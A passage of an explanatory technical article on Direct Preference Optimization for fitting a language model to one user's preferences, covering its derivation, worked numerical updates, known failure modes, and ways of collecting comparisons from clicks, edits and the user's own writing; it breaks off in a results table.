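# Direct Preference Optimization for individual users: how it works and where it fails

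## Learning from one person's choices between two answers

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on people's choices between answers. Someone picks one of two answers to the same request, and training makes the picked answer more probable relative to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler replacement for the reinforcement learning that AI companies were using for the same purpose. Developers mostly apply DPO to the choices of many people at once, but it can also run on one person's choices, so that the model learns to write the way that person likes or to give weight to what that person cares about.

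A user asks for an email to a supplier about a late order, and the model produces two drafts. The first opens with the hope that the email finds the supplier well, says that delays happen to everyone, and asks for a delivery date in the fourth sentence. The second reads, in full, "Our order of 12 May hasn't arrived. When will it?" She picks the short one.

Her click yields a preference pair, consisting of a prompt, the answer she preferred and the answer she rejected. Papers usually write these as $x$, $y_w$ and $y_l$, with *w* for the winner and *l* for the loser. The rater is the person whose choices supply the pairs, in this case the user herself. ChatGPT has collected choices similarly. Lambert (2025) reproduces a screen in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* on which ChatGPT showed him two replies side by side. Their content is so similar that he uses them to illustrate how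 noisy such choices can be.

A single pair provides very little information. She may have preferred an email because it was short, because it was blunt, or because it had no greeting, and the pair doesn't show which. It also doesn't show how strongly she preferred it. Some interfaces ask raters for the strength of a preference, on a scale of up to eight points, but Lambert notes that developers usually reduce the answer to a win or loss before training. The preferred email also only has to be better than the other draft, so both could be bad.

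*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a real pair of answers from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking recent sources. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, presumably because it was right, but a rater who likes long, cautious answers would have made the same choice.

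### The model as a set of probabilities

To see what training can do with a pair, it helps to look at how a language model produces an answer. It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiply the probabilities of the tokens in an answer and the result is the probability of the whole answer. The model therefore amounts to a probability distribution over all possible answers to a prompt, which researchers call a policy and write as $\pi(y \mid x)$. Since the products become tiny, everyone works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

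$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it.

Suppose that the blunt email has ten tokens and the courteous one forty, and that the model gives each token a probability of one half. The blunt email then has a log-probability of about −6.9, or roughly one chance in a thousand, and the courteous one has −27.7, or about one in a trillion. The gap reflects only length, not quality or anyone's taste, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This is one reason why it's more useful to measure how much training has changed an answer's log-probability than to use the log-probability itself. The change is measured against the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before training.

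The most direct way to change those numbers is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the log-probability of answers that somebody has supplied. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, which answers a question and then stops. In Lambert's example, the raw version of a large Llama model was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied the right name, then continued into unrelated legislation and calendar trivia.

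SFT could serve the email user too, but she would have to write the emails she wants the model to imitate, which is the work she wanted to avoid by asking for a draft. Liu and colleagues observe that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Running SFT on only the drafts she picked would spare her the writing, but it would discard the rejected draft in each pair. The model would see plenty of short emails, but nothing in the data would mark the courteous draft as something to avoid.

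### From choices to scores

Using both halves of the pair requires some assumption about how choices come about. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score $r(x, y)$ for the rater, and that the chance of her preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

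The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two emails have equal scores, she picks each 50% of the time. If the blunt one is a point ahead, she picks it 73% of the time, and if it is three points ahead, 95% of the time, so the model still allows for her sometimes choosing the courteous draft. Scores of 2 and 1 predict the same behavior as scores of 12 and 11, so no number of comparisons can reveal how good an answer is in absolute terms.

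The assumption is convenient but somewhat crude, because a single scale of scores can't represent someone who usually prefers blunt to warm, warm to formal, and formal to blunt. Lambert warns that people's measured preferences may be inconsistent in this way, that they change over time, and that the screen layout can affect which option people choose. He considers the formula a useful approximation that often works well.

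To build a reward model from the formula, the developer takes a language model, replaces its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and trains it to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher number than the rejected one. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$, which is 0.69 when the model scores the two drafts equally and 0.31 when it scores the blunt one a point higher. With enough pairs, the reward model can learn to score emails that the rater has never seen.

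### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The older route from comparisons to a changed model, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), builds on such a reward model. Developers begin with SFT, have the resulting model write pairs of answers, and ask people to choose. They fit a reward model to the choices. Then the policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The policy doesn't have a free hand, because the objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

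$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here, it is the log-probability of an answer under the new policy minus its log-probability under the reference model, averaged over answers drawn from the new policy. It is zero when the policy and the reference model agree completely. $\beta$ (beta) sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

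For example, suppose only the two emails are possible and the reference model writes the blunt one 10% of the time. A policy that writes it half the time has a KL divergence of 0.51 from the reference, and one that writes it 90% of the time has a divergence of 1.76. If the blunt email scores one point more than the courteous one, going from 10% to 90% adds 0.8 to the average score. With beta at 0.1, the penalty for this change is 0.18, well below the gain. With beta at 1, the penalty is 1.76, so the policy does better to stay closer to the reference.

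Training penalizes movement because the reward model has captured what people like only for answers resembling the ones they compared. If the email user picked the shorter draft every time, a reward model trained on her choices might give its top score to an email consisting of the word "Late." Rafailov and colleagues give this limitation as a reason for the penalty, and add that the penalty preserves variety, since a policy trained without it can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

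RLHF works, and early versions of ChatGPT were trained with it, but the developer has to train and hold several large models and keep generating new text throughout the last stage. DPO keeps the objective above but uses a loss that can be computed directly from the pairs, so it needs neither a separate reward model nor text generation during training. This simplifies training for a company with one model, and it may determine whether training a model for each user is feasible.

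### One person among many raters

Nothing so far requires the choices to come from one person, and usually they don't. In the standard practice, called pooled training, the developer trains one model on many people's comparisons without identifying who made each one. This is sensible where people agree. Almost everyone who asks who the president of South Africa is wants the name of the current one, and a thousand raters will establish that more reliably than one.

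Other choices are a matter of taste. Lambert offers two replies to someone panicking about a presentation the next day. One briskly tells them to practice, sleep and stop overthinking; the other acknowledges the stress before suggesting a quick run-through and some rest. Neither is a mistake, and different people will want different ones, but pooled training still produces a single tendency. Lambert thinks this is why RLHF tends to make models wordy. Raters on average like longer and more complete answers, though some users, including the email user, don't.

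Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that if 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats, a model that learns from the pool will favor directness and suit the 40% badly. The mismatches also add up across traits. If people split 60/40 on formality, detail and tone, and the three are independent, only about 22% of people side with the majority on all three. A model that follows the majority on every trait would then mismatch nearly four in five users on at least one. Real traits surely correlate, which would lower that figure, but users who match the majority on every trait are still rarer than the term "average user" suggests.

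Gârbacea also invokes Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem adds less to the argument than it seems to, because the 60/40 example makes the point without it and, as Gârbacea concedes, its formal conditions don't carry over to the averaged scores of RLHF.

Disagreements about values raise the same problem with more at stake. If a user asks whether to turn down a promotion to stay near an ailing parent, one answer may be based on ambition and another on duty to family, and pooling people's choices won't identify the correct one. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) starts from requests for this kind of advice. It describes each user by a profile from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values and tries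 several ways of fitting answers to that profile, including DPO.

### Ways to fit a model to one person

Before training a model, the user could try writing an instruction, such as "keep my emails short and blunt", for the model to read before every request. This takes a minute and needs no comparisons, but she has to know what she likes and be able to put it into words. Many people can recognize a good email without being able to say what makes it good.

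The software can save her the repetition by storing a short description of her and adding it to each prompt. *YNTP-100* (2025), a benchmark built on data from 100 people, includes a brief description with no examples as its minimal form of personalization. The software could instead put examples in the prompt, such as emails she has sent or drafts she has picked. Once there are too many to fit, a retrieval system has to select the relevant ones. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the quality of the selection then limits the quality of the results.

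All of these leave the model's weights unchanged. Gârbacea sees limits in that, since summarizing a long history to fit the prompt loses detail, and a prompt may change the surface of an answer more easily than the reasoning behind it. But training, according to *Reflections and New Directions*, needs a large amount of data from each user, risks fitting that user's accidental patterns, and takes extra computation. Gârbacea expects a mixture to work best, with prompts handling immediate needs and training handling lasting tastes. Only trials can show how the two compare in practice.

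Keeping a separate copy of a model with billions of weights for every user would be far too expensive, so developers usually train an adapter, a small set of added weights, while the main model stays frozen. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a large matrix of the model's weights and trains only the thin ones. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights, while two thin matrices, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, hold 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many. Software can store one adapter for the email user and another for her colleague, and load whichever it needs.

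That makes it possible to run DPO on one person's choices, but not necessarily wise. The email user preferred a short, blunt draft without a greeting, addressed to one late supplier. From a few dozen choices like that, does DPO learn her taste in emails, her taste in general, or some quirk of the drafts she happened to see? And under what conditions does it produce a model that suits her less well than the one she started with?

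## The DPO loss: derivation and a worked update

Researchers had derived an exact solution to the RLHF objective before DPO existed. It gives the best policy for a given set of scores. Rafailov and colleagues inverted it to find the scores that would make a given policy the best one. Each step of the derivation assumes something about the user, the model or the data, and some of those assumptions are doubtful when the data are a few dozen clicks from one person.

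### The best policy for known scores

Suppose for now that the scores $r(x, y)$ are known. For a single prompt, RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes the average score minus the KL penalty. Both terms are averages over the policy's own answers, so they fit inside one expectation:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

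Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimization of the average of $\log(\pi / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Now build a new distribution. Take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and divide by whatever total makes the results add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \exp\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \exp\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

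The total $Z(x)$ goes by the name of partition function. In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimize becomes

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big) - \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$.

In the earlier example of two emails to a late supplier, the reference model writes the blunt email 10% of the time, and the blunt email scores one point higher than the courteous one. With beta at 1, the blunt email gets a weight of 0.1 × *e*, or about 0.27, against 0.9 for the courteous one, so the best policy writes the blunt email 23% of the time. With beta at 0.1, its weight rises to 0.1 × *e*¹⁰, or about 2,203, and the best policy writes it 99.96% of the time.

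This step assumes that training can set the probability of every answer to every prompt independently. That isn't possible in a real model, because all its answers depend on the same weights. The formula also gives zero probability to any answer that has zero probability under the reference model, however much the user would have liked it.

Using the formula directly, by scoring answers and reweighting them, is impractical because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. With two emails, the sum has two terms, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁰⁰ different answers of forty tokens.

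### From the policy back to the scores

The way around $Z(x)$ is to solve the formula for the score. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

This is only algebra and adds no assumption about people, but it does require $\pi^*$ to be the best policy for $r$. In the example with beta at 1, the blunt email rose from 10% to 23.2%, a log-ratio of 0.84, while the courteous one fell from 90% to 76.8%, a log-ratio of −0.16. The log-ratios differ by exactly one point, as the scores did.

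$Z(x)$ is still in the equation, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and disappears:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

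The derivation assumes that the user's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, which crudely reduces preferences to a single scale of scores. It also needs both answers to share a prompt. An email to a supplier and a note to a friend answer different prompts, so their partition functions would differ and wouldn't cancel. Rafailov and colleagues show that $Z(x)$ also cancels in the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to longer lists, so the user can also rank four drafts of the same message.

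The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. Training then looks for the weights that make the user's actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

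Here $h_\theta(y)$ is an answer's log-ratio with the policy under training in place of $\pi^*$, and the expectation is an average over the collected pairs. The loss is minimized at $\pi^*$ only if there are enough pairs to reflect how often she would choose each answer and some setting of the weights produces $\pi^*$.

An answer's implicit reward is beta times its log-ratio, and the margin is the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. The loss for a pair is therefore $-\log \sigma(\text{margin})$, which is the reward-model loss with the implicit reward in place of a separate model's score. This is why the subtitle of the 2023 paper calls a language model "secretly a reward model". Rafailov and colleagues also prove, under mild assumptions, that the implicit reward can express any pattern of preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward model can. The substitution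 loses only the absolute level of the scores for each prompt, which can't be inferred from comparisons anyway.

The DPO loss has no term that identifies the rater. The personalized variant P-DPO makes the policy depend on the user as well as the prompt.

### A worked update

Training lowers the loss by following its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights changes the loss fastest. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(m)$ with respect to the margin $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$, and the reference model is frozen, so its terms drop out:

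$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Training moves against the gradient. The term with $y_w$ then pushes the preferred answer's log-probability up, and the term with $y_l$ pushes the rejected answer's down. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ sets how hard the pair pushes, according to how wrongly the implicit rewards rank it. A pair with a margin of −1 has a weight of 0.73, while one with a margin of 3 has a weight of 0.05 and hardly matters any more. (An appendix to the 2023 paper prints this weight with the two answers swapped, which would concentrate training on the pairs that the model already gets right. The version in the main text is correct.)

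The weight is necessary. When Rafailov and colleagues trained without it, simply raising the probability of preferred answers and lowering that of rejected ones, the model could degenerate.

Suppose the email user has compared two reminders about an unpaid invoice. The reference model gives the reminder she preferred a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38, which makes the rejected reminder about seven times as probable. Beta is 0.1. After some training steps, the policy gives the preferred reminder −39 and the rejected one −42.

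| | Before training | After some steps |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, preferred | −40 | −39 |
| Log-probability, rejected | −38 | −42 |
| Implicit reward, preferred | 0 | 0.1 |
| Implicit reward, rejected | 0 | −0.4 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.5 |
| Predicted chance of her choice | 50% | 62% |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.474 |
| Weight of the pair | 0.5 | 0.378 |

The margin starts at zero even though the reference model favors the reminder she rejected. Every pair starts at zero because the policy is still identical to the reference model, so all log-ratios are zero. The weight therefore measures how wrongly the policy ranks a pair relative to the reference model, and at the first step a pair that the reference model gets badly wrong has the same weight as one it gets right.

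Four fifths of the new margin comes from making the rejected reminder less probable. The loss would be the same if the preferred reminder had gained four and the other had lost one, because it depends only on the difference between the two changes. According to the documentation for Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, part of the open-source library TRL, DPO usually widens the margin by making rejected answers less probable. The preferred answer may even lose probability while the loss improves, which researchers call likelihood displacement.

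The policy now makes the preferred reminder about twenty times as probable as the rejected one, up from one seventh as probable. Yet in the loss, this corresponds to a predicted probability of only 62% that she picks it. For a prediction of 90%, the margin has to be ln 9, or about 2.2. With beta at 0.1, the difference between the log-ratios then has to be about 22, so the odds between the two reminders have to shift by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

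The change is less drastic per token. If each reminder has twenty tokens and the change is spread evenly across them, each token of the preferred reminder becomes about 1.7 times as probable, and each token of the rejected one becomes less probable by the same factor. A shift of this size in every token is still enough to affect other emails, including ones that have nothing to do with invoices.

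### Beta and the reference model

Beta sets how strongly changes in log-probability affect the predicted preference. A 90% prediction requires a log-ratio difference of 22 when beta is 0.1, 4.4 when it is 0.5, and 2.2 when it is 1. A lower beta therefore lets the policy move further before the loss on her preference becomes small. This matches beta's role in the RLHF objective, where a lower value reduces the penalty for diverging from the reference model.

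OpenAI's guide to DPO gives beta a range of 0 to 2, where high values favor the model's previous behavior and low values favor the new preferences. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* recommends 0.01 to 0.5 and warns that a value of 0 stops the model from learning. This happens because beta multiplies the whole margin in the DPO loss. When beta is 0, the margin is always 0, the loss stays at 0.693, and the gradient is 0. In the RLHF objective, by contrast, a beta of 0 removes the penalty and leaves the policy unconstrained.

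Lowering beta therefore moves the optimum further from the reference model, but it also shrinks the gradient of each pair. The second effect is weaker in practice than the formula suggests, because common optimizers such as AdamW rescale gradients. It still explains why Hugging Face can describe beta as the strength of the preference signal while Google describes it as closeness to the baseline. For a user with few pairs and a short training run, the number of steps and the learning rate may limit how far the model moves before beta does.

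DPO scores each answer's log-probability relative to the reference model's, which keeps an answer's length from counting against it at the start. The reference model also anchors training, because the policy gets credit only for what it changes. By default, Hugging Face's trainer uses the model as it was before training as the reference. It can compute the reference log-probabilities for all the pairs in advance, or, with a new adapter, switch the adapter off to get the reference model back. Per-user training therefore doesn't need a second copy of the large model.

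The derivation doesn't depend on where the pairs come from, but DPO works best when the reference model could plausibly have written them. If the model that produced the pairs isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first running SFT on the preferred answers and using the result as the reference. OpenAI's guide gives similar advice, and Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* suggests that one or two passes of SFT over the preferred answers are typically enough. For the email user, SFT would make the model more likely to write drafts like the ones she picked, and DPO would then train it to favor those over the drafts she turned down.

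### What the pairs leave untested

DPO is an offline method, meaning it trains on a fixed set of answers and never has the policy write new ones. The loss includes only the probabilities of the answers in the pairs. In the invoice example, the two reminders together account for less than one part in ten quadrillion of the reference model's probability. The rest, which the loss omits, covers practically everything the user will ever read.

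An example with three possible answers shows how much this leaves undetermined. The reference model writes a blunt email 10% of the time, a courteous one 80% of the time, and one containing only the word "Late." 10% of the time. The user has compared only the blunt and courteous emails, and preferred the blunt one.

| | Blunt | Courteous | "Late." | DPO loss at beta 0.1 | KL divergence from reference |
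|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.693 | 0 |
| Policy A | 48% | 48% | 4% | 0.595 | 0.47 |
| Policy B | 5% | 5% | 90% | 0.595 | 1.80 |

Policies A and B have the same DPO loss because both make the two emails equally probable. RLHF would treat them differently. Under policy B, nine out of ten sampled answers would be "Late.", so the reward model would score that email often, and the KL penalty would be almost four times as high. The reward model might still overrate "Late." because its training data included no comparison with that email, but the KL penalty would count against policy B.

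In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem about this difference. DPO can guarantee a near-optimal policy only if the data cover every answer that any candidate policy might favor. RLHF needs good coverage only for policies close to the reference model, because its penalty, measured on text newly sampled from the policy, keeps the policy close to that model. They also prove that a DPO policy can end up with infinite KL divergence from the reference model, even though the derivation of DPO starts from a KL penalty.

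Training doesn't have to lead to policy B. In a real network, raising the probability of the blunt email also raises that of similar emails, and DPO works only because of such generalization. Song and colleagues themselves note that when all the answers in the data are mediocre, shared weights can let DPO extrapolate to a better answer that no pair contains. But whether the model generalizes from her invoice reminder to short emails, rude emails or emails about money depends on the network and the other pairs.

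Their remedy, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss for the pairs and adds a KL penalty on text that the policy generates during training. This requires more computation but no further choices from the user. HyPO beat DPO on general chat benchmarks and at summarizing Reddit posts, where it also stayed closer to the reference model.

Another remedy is on-policy DPO, which means collecting fresh pairs from the current policy and training again. In the experiments in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), this outperformed training on a fixed set and improved steadily from round to round. If policy B emerged, the user would see "Late." in the next round and could reject it, though this would take more of her time.

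### When DPO and RLHF agree

DPO optimizes the same objective as RLHF if the user's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the policy can represent any distribution, the pairs cover the possible answers with many comparisons each, and training reaches the minimum. With one user's data, the requirement for many comparisons fails first. She compares the two reminders only once, and a 100% preference best explains a single click, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows toward infinity and never reaches a minimum. Label smoothing and IPO, an alternative loss, are meant to limit this growth.

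Even with unlimited data, the equivalence fails if the policy isn't flexible enough. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) constructs a case with three answers worth 2, 3 and 1 points. The reference model produces each answer a third of the time. The policy has a single adjustable weight, and it can't make the 2-point answer more probable without making the 3-point answer less probable. The data mostly compare the 2-point answer with the 1-point answer.

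DPO adjusts the weight to favor the 2-point answer, because this fits most of the comparisons. If beta is 2 and we count only those comparisons, the probabilities become 51% for the 2-point answer, 19% for the 3-point answer and 31% for the 1-point answer. The average score drops from 2 to 1.88, so training on perfectly accurate preferences has made the policy worse. RLHF would adjust the weight in the opposite direction, because it uses the scores of all three answers, weighted by how often the policy writes them.

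The example proves that the reversal can happen, but not that it's common in language models, which have far more than one weight. It's still a fair warning for personal adapters, which have far fewer weights than the full model. If the email user has compared "brief but polite" with "long and polite" fifty times and has hardly ever seen a blunt draft, DPO may teach the adapter to write brief, polite drafts instead of the blunt ones she likes best. Gopalan and colleagues prove more generally that the outcome depends on how often each comparison occurs. In their tests, language models trained with AuxDPO, a modified loss with extra variables, predicted held-out preferences better than those trained with DPO.

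However, the separate reward model isn't always an advantage. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs one case where RLHF produces the better policy and another where DPO does, depending on what the reward model and the policy can each represent.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the best policy gives the preferred answer the higher probability, and that a reference model that strongly favors the rejected answer can prevent this. In the invoice example, the reference model gives the preferred reminder a log-probability 2 lower than the rejected one's. If the preferred reminder's true score is 0.1 higher and beta is 0.1, the best policy narrows that gap by only 1, so the rejected reminder is still 2.7 times as probable. By then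 the loss would have fallen from 0.693 to 0.644, and the accuracy reported by Hugging Face's trainer would count the pair as correct because it compares implicit rewards.

It's a useful warning about reading training logs, but a less convincing case against the equivalence. The algebra holds whichever answer is more probable under the best policy, and Yang and colleagues grant that RLHF would also leave the rejected reminder more probable, as the right compromise between score and penalty. It also isn't obvious that the preferred answer should always end up more probable. If the email user had preferred the forty-token courteous draft to the ten-token blunt one, its exact wording would have started out about a billion times less probable simply because it's longer. The model could learn to write courteous emails without that draft ever becoming the more probable of the two.

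DPO and RLHF share a further limit when data is pooled from several raters. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that when raters differ, both methods still arrive at the same policy if they use the same beta, but this policy doesn't maximize the raters' average satisfaction. Training on one person's choices removes the disagreement between raters, but not that person's own inconsistency.

### DPO since 2023

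In the original experiments, Rafailov and colleagues used models of up to 6 billion weights. On movie reviews, where a classifier supplied the true score, DPO scored higher than PPO at every level of KL divergence. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, and human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. DPO also did well on a dataset of 170,000 dialogues. These results made DPO popular. But they come from pooled preferences and models that are small by today's standards, so they don't show that DPO can learn one person's taste.

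DPO has since become a standard tool with a very large number of variants. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by whether they change the data, the learning procedure, the constraint that keeps the policy near the reference model, or properties of the output such as length. Hugging Face's trainer offers fifteen loss options and uses the 2023 version by default. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) calls DPO one of the most widely used methods for learning from preferences. New variants such as *LSC-DPO* (2026) were still appearing in October 2026.

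Reinforcement learning, meanwhile, has come to need less computation. PPO needs an extra model, the critic, to estimate how well an answer is going, and the survey lists newer algorithms that do without it, including group relative policy optimization (GRPO). These algorithms still have to generate text and score it. Scoring is easy when a program can check the answer, as with mathematics or code. But no program can check whether an email sounds right to a particular person, so learning from pairs is still appealing for tasks like this.

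The commercial services reflect that split. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* lists DPO for GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family. For the reasoning models o4-mini and GPT-5, it lists only reinforcement fine-tuning, which uses scores from automated graders. Microsoft moved the GPT-5 option from private preview to restricted general availability in May 2026. It offers only SFT for the open models on its list, such as Llama 3.3.

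OpenAI recommends DPO for getting the tone and style of chat messages right, but it is closing its fine-tuning service. The closure covers every kind of fine-tuning, so it isn't a judgment on DPO. OpenAI shut out organizations new to fine-tuning on May 7, 2026. It shut out those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days on July 2. The remaining customers can't start new training jobs after January 6, 2027. GPT-4.1 and its fine-tuned versions shut down on January 14, so a user can lose a model trained on their preferences when its base model is retired.

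Google still offers DPO for its Gemini models under the name "preference tuning". *Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI*, a post on Google's developer forum, identifies the method as DPO. The current instructions use Gemini 3.5 Flash as the example. Google trains an adapter and accepts up to 10 million text examples, but by default it guarantees each customer only one tuning job at a time. These terms suit a company with one house style better than a service with a thousand users who each want a different style.

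Open models are more practical for per-user training. Hugging Face's trainer runs DPO with an adapter in about ten lines of code, on models small enough for a single graphics card, and the developer keeps both the base model and the adapters. It is harder to get pairs from the user that reflect what she actually likes.

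## Collecting and choosing a user's comparisons

In the invoice example, four fifths of the margin came from making the rejected reminder less probable. What DPO learns about a user therefore depends heavily on which answers her preferred ones were compared with. If the rejected answers are drafts the model tends to write, training weakens habits she would otherwise keep seeing. Using rejected answers from elsewhere may discourage things the model would never have written, or even things she likes.

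### Choices and ratings in a chat

The simplest way to collect comparisons is for a chat program to show the user two replies to her request and let her click one. Cai and Li (2025) note in *Users as Annotators* that users are the best judges of replies to their own questions, but that nobody checks the quality of their clicks. Both replies usually come from the same model, so the rejected one is typical of what the model writes. If she rejects a draft to a supplier that begins "I hope you are well", DPO lowers the probability of an opening the model often uses. But two replies from the same model are often so alike that she has no real reason to pick either.

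Other programs have the user score each reply. The developer can then pair two replies to the same prompt and label the higher-scoring one as preferred. Scores of 72 and 70 show a preference less clearly than scores of 90 and 30, but DPO treats both pairs identically because its loss uses only the order. The developer can drop pairs with close scores, though this leaves fewer to train on. In datasets such as PRISM, where the replies come from many models, a reply may also score low because a weaker model made a mistake that the model being trained wouldn't make.

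A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is harder to use because each prompt usually has only one reply, and DPO can't pair replies to different prompts. Two related methods, KTO and BCO, work without pairs by comparing each reply's implicit reward with a shared reference point.

### Edits

When the user corrects a draft before sending it, the edited text becomes the preferred answer and the draft becomes the rejected one. Edits are more specific than clicks. Suppose the model writes "Our order of 12 May hasn't arrived. When will it? Thank you so much for your patience." and she deletes the last sentence. Both versions have the same tokens up to that point, with the same probabilities, so those tokens cancel exactly in the DPO loss. All that remains is the choice between stopping and thanking the supplier, and the model learns to stop. (Very similar pairs can also cause likelihood displacement.)

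The cancellation also means DPO learns nothing from the text she left alone before her first change, whether she liked it or was in a hurry. In *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) found related problems in PRELUDE, a benchmark where a simulated user edits a model's emails and summaries. The user edits only inadequate drafts, so a draft that meets 65% of the user's preferences can look the same as one that meets them all. The draft also influenced what the simulated user wrote. In their replacement benchmark, the user and the model write separately and the software compares the results. GPT-4o simulates the user, so the benchmark can't measure how strongly a draft sways a real person.

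### The user's own writing against the model's

Emails that the user has already written can serve as preferred answers, so the user doesn't have to click to choose between answers. The developer pairs each email with a prompt it could answer, has the model answer the same prompt, and treats the model's version as rejected. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) describes DITTO, a method built on this idea. DITTO assumes that people prefer their own text to anything the model writes, so seven emails with ten model answers each give 70 pairs.

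DITTO starts with a short round of SFT on the person's texts and freezes the result as the reference model. The model then answers each prompt several times, DPO trains it on pairs drawn from these texts and answers, and the updated model writes new answers for the next round. In each batch, 70% of the pairs rank the person's text above one of the newest answers, and 20% rank it above an older one. The other 10% rank a newer answer above an older one, on the assumption that the model improves from round to round.

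The new answers matter because the model learns little from a rejected answer once it has stopped writing that way. When Shaikh and colleagues generated all the rejected answers at the start, DITTO's win rate fell from 70.1% to 57.3%. Updating the reference model each round gave an even lower win rate of 45.8%, probably because it let the model overfit.

They tested DITTO on 20 authors of emails, blog posts and news articles, with seven training texts per author. GPT-4 judged which of two outputs sounded more like the author. DITTO, running on the small model Mistral 7B, won 77% of its comparisons with other methods, and SFT on the same texts won 65%. In a separate study, 16 people each supplied four emails, either by editing GPT-4's drafts or by starting afresh. They changed nearly half of the typical draft. They then compared outputs for two new tasks without knowing which method had produced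 them:

| Method | Share of comparisons won |
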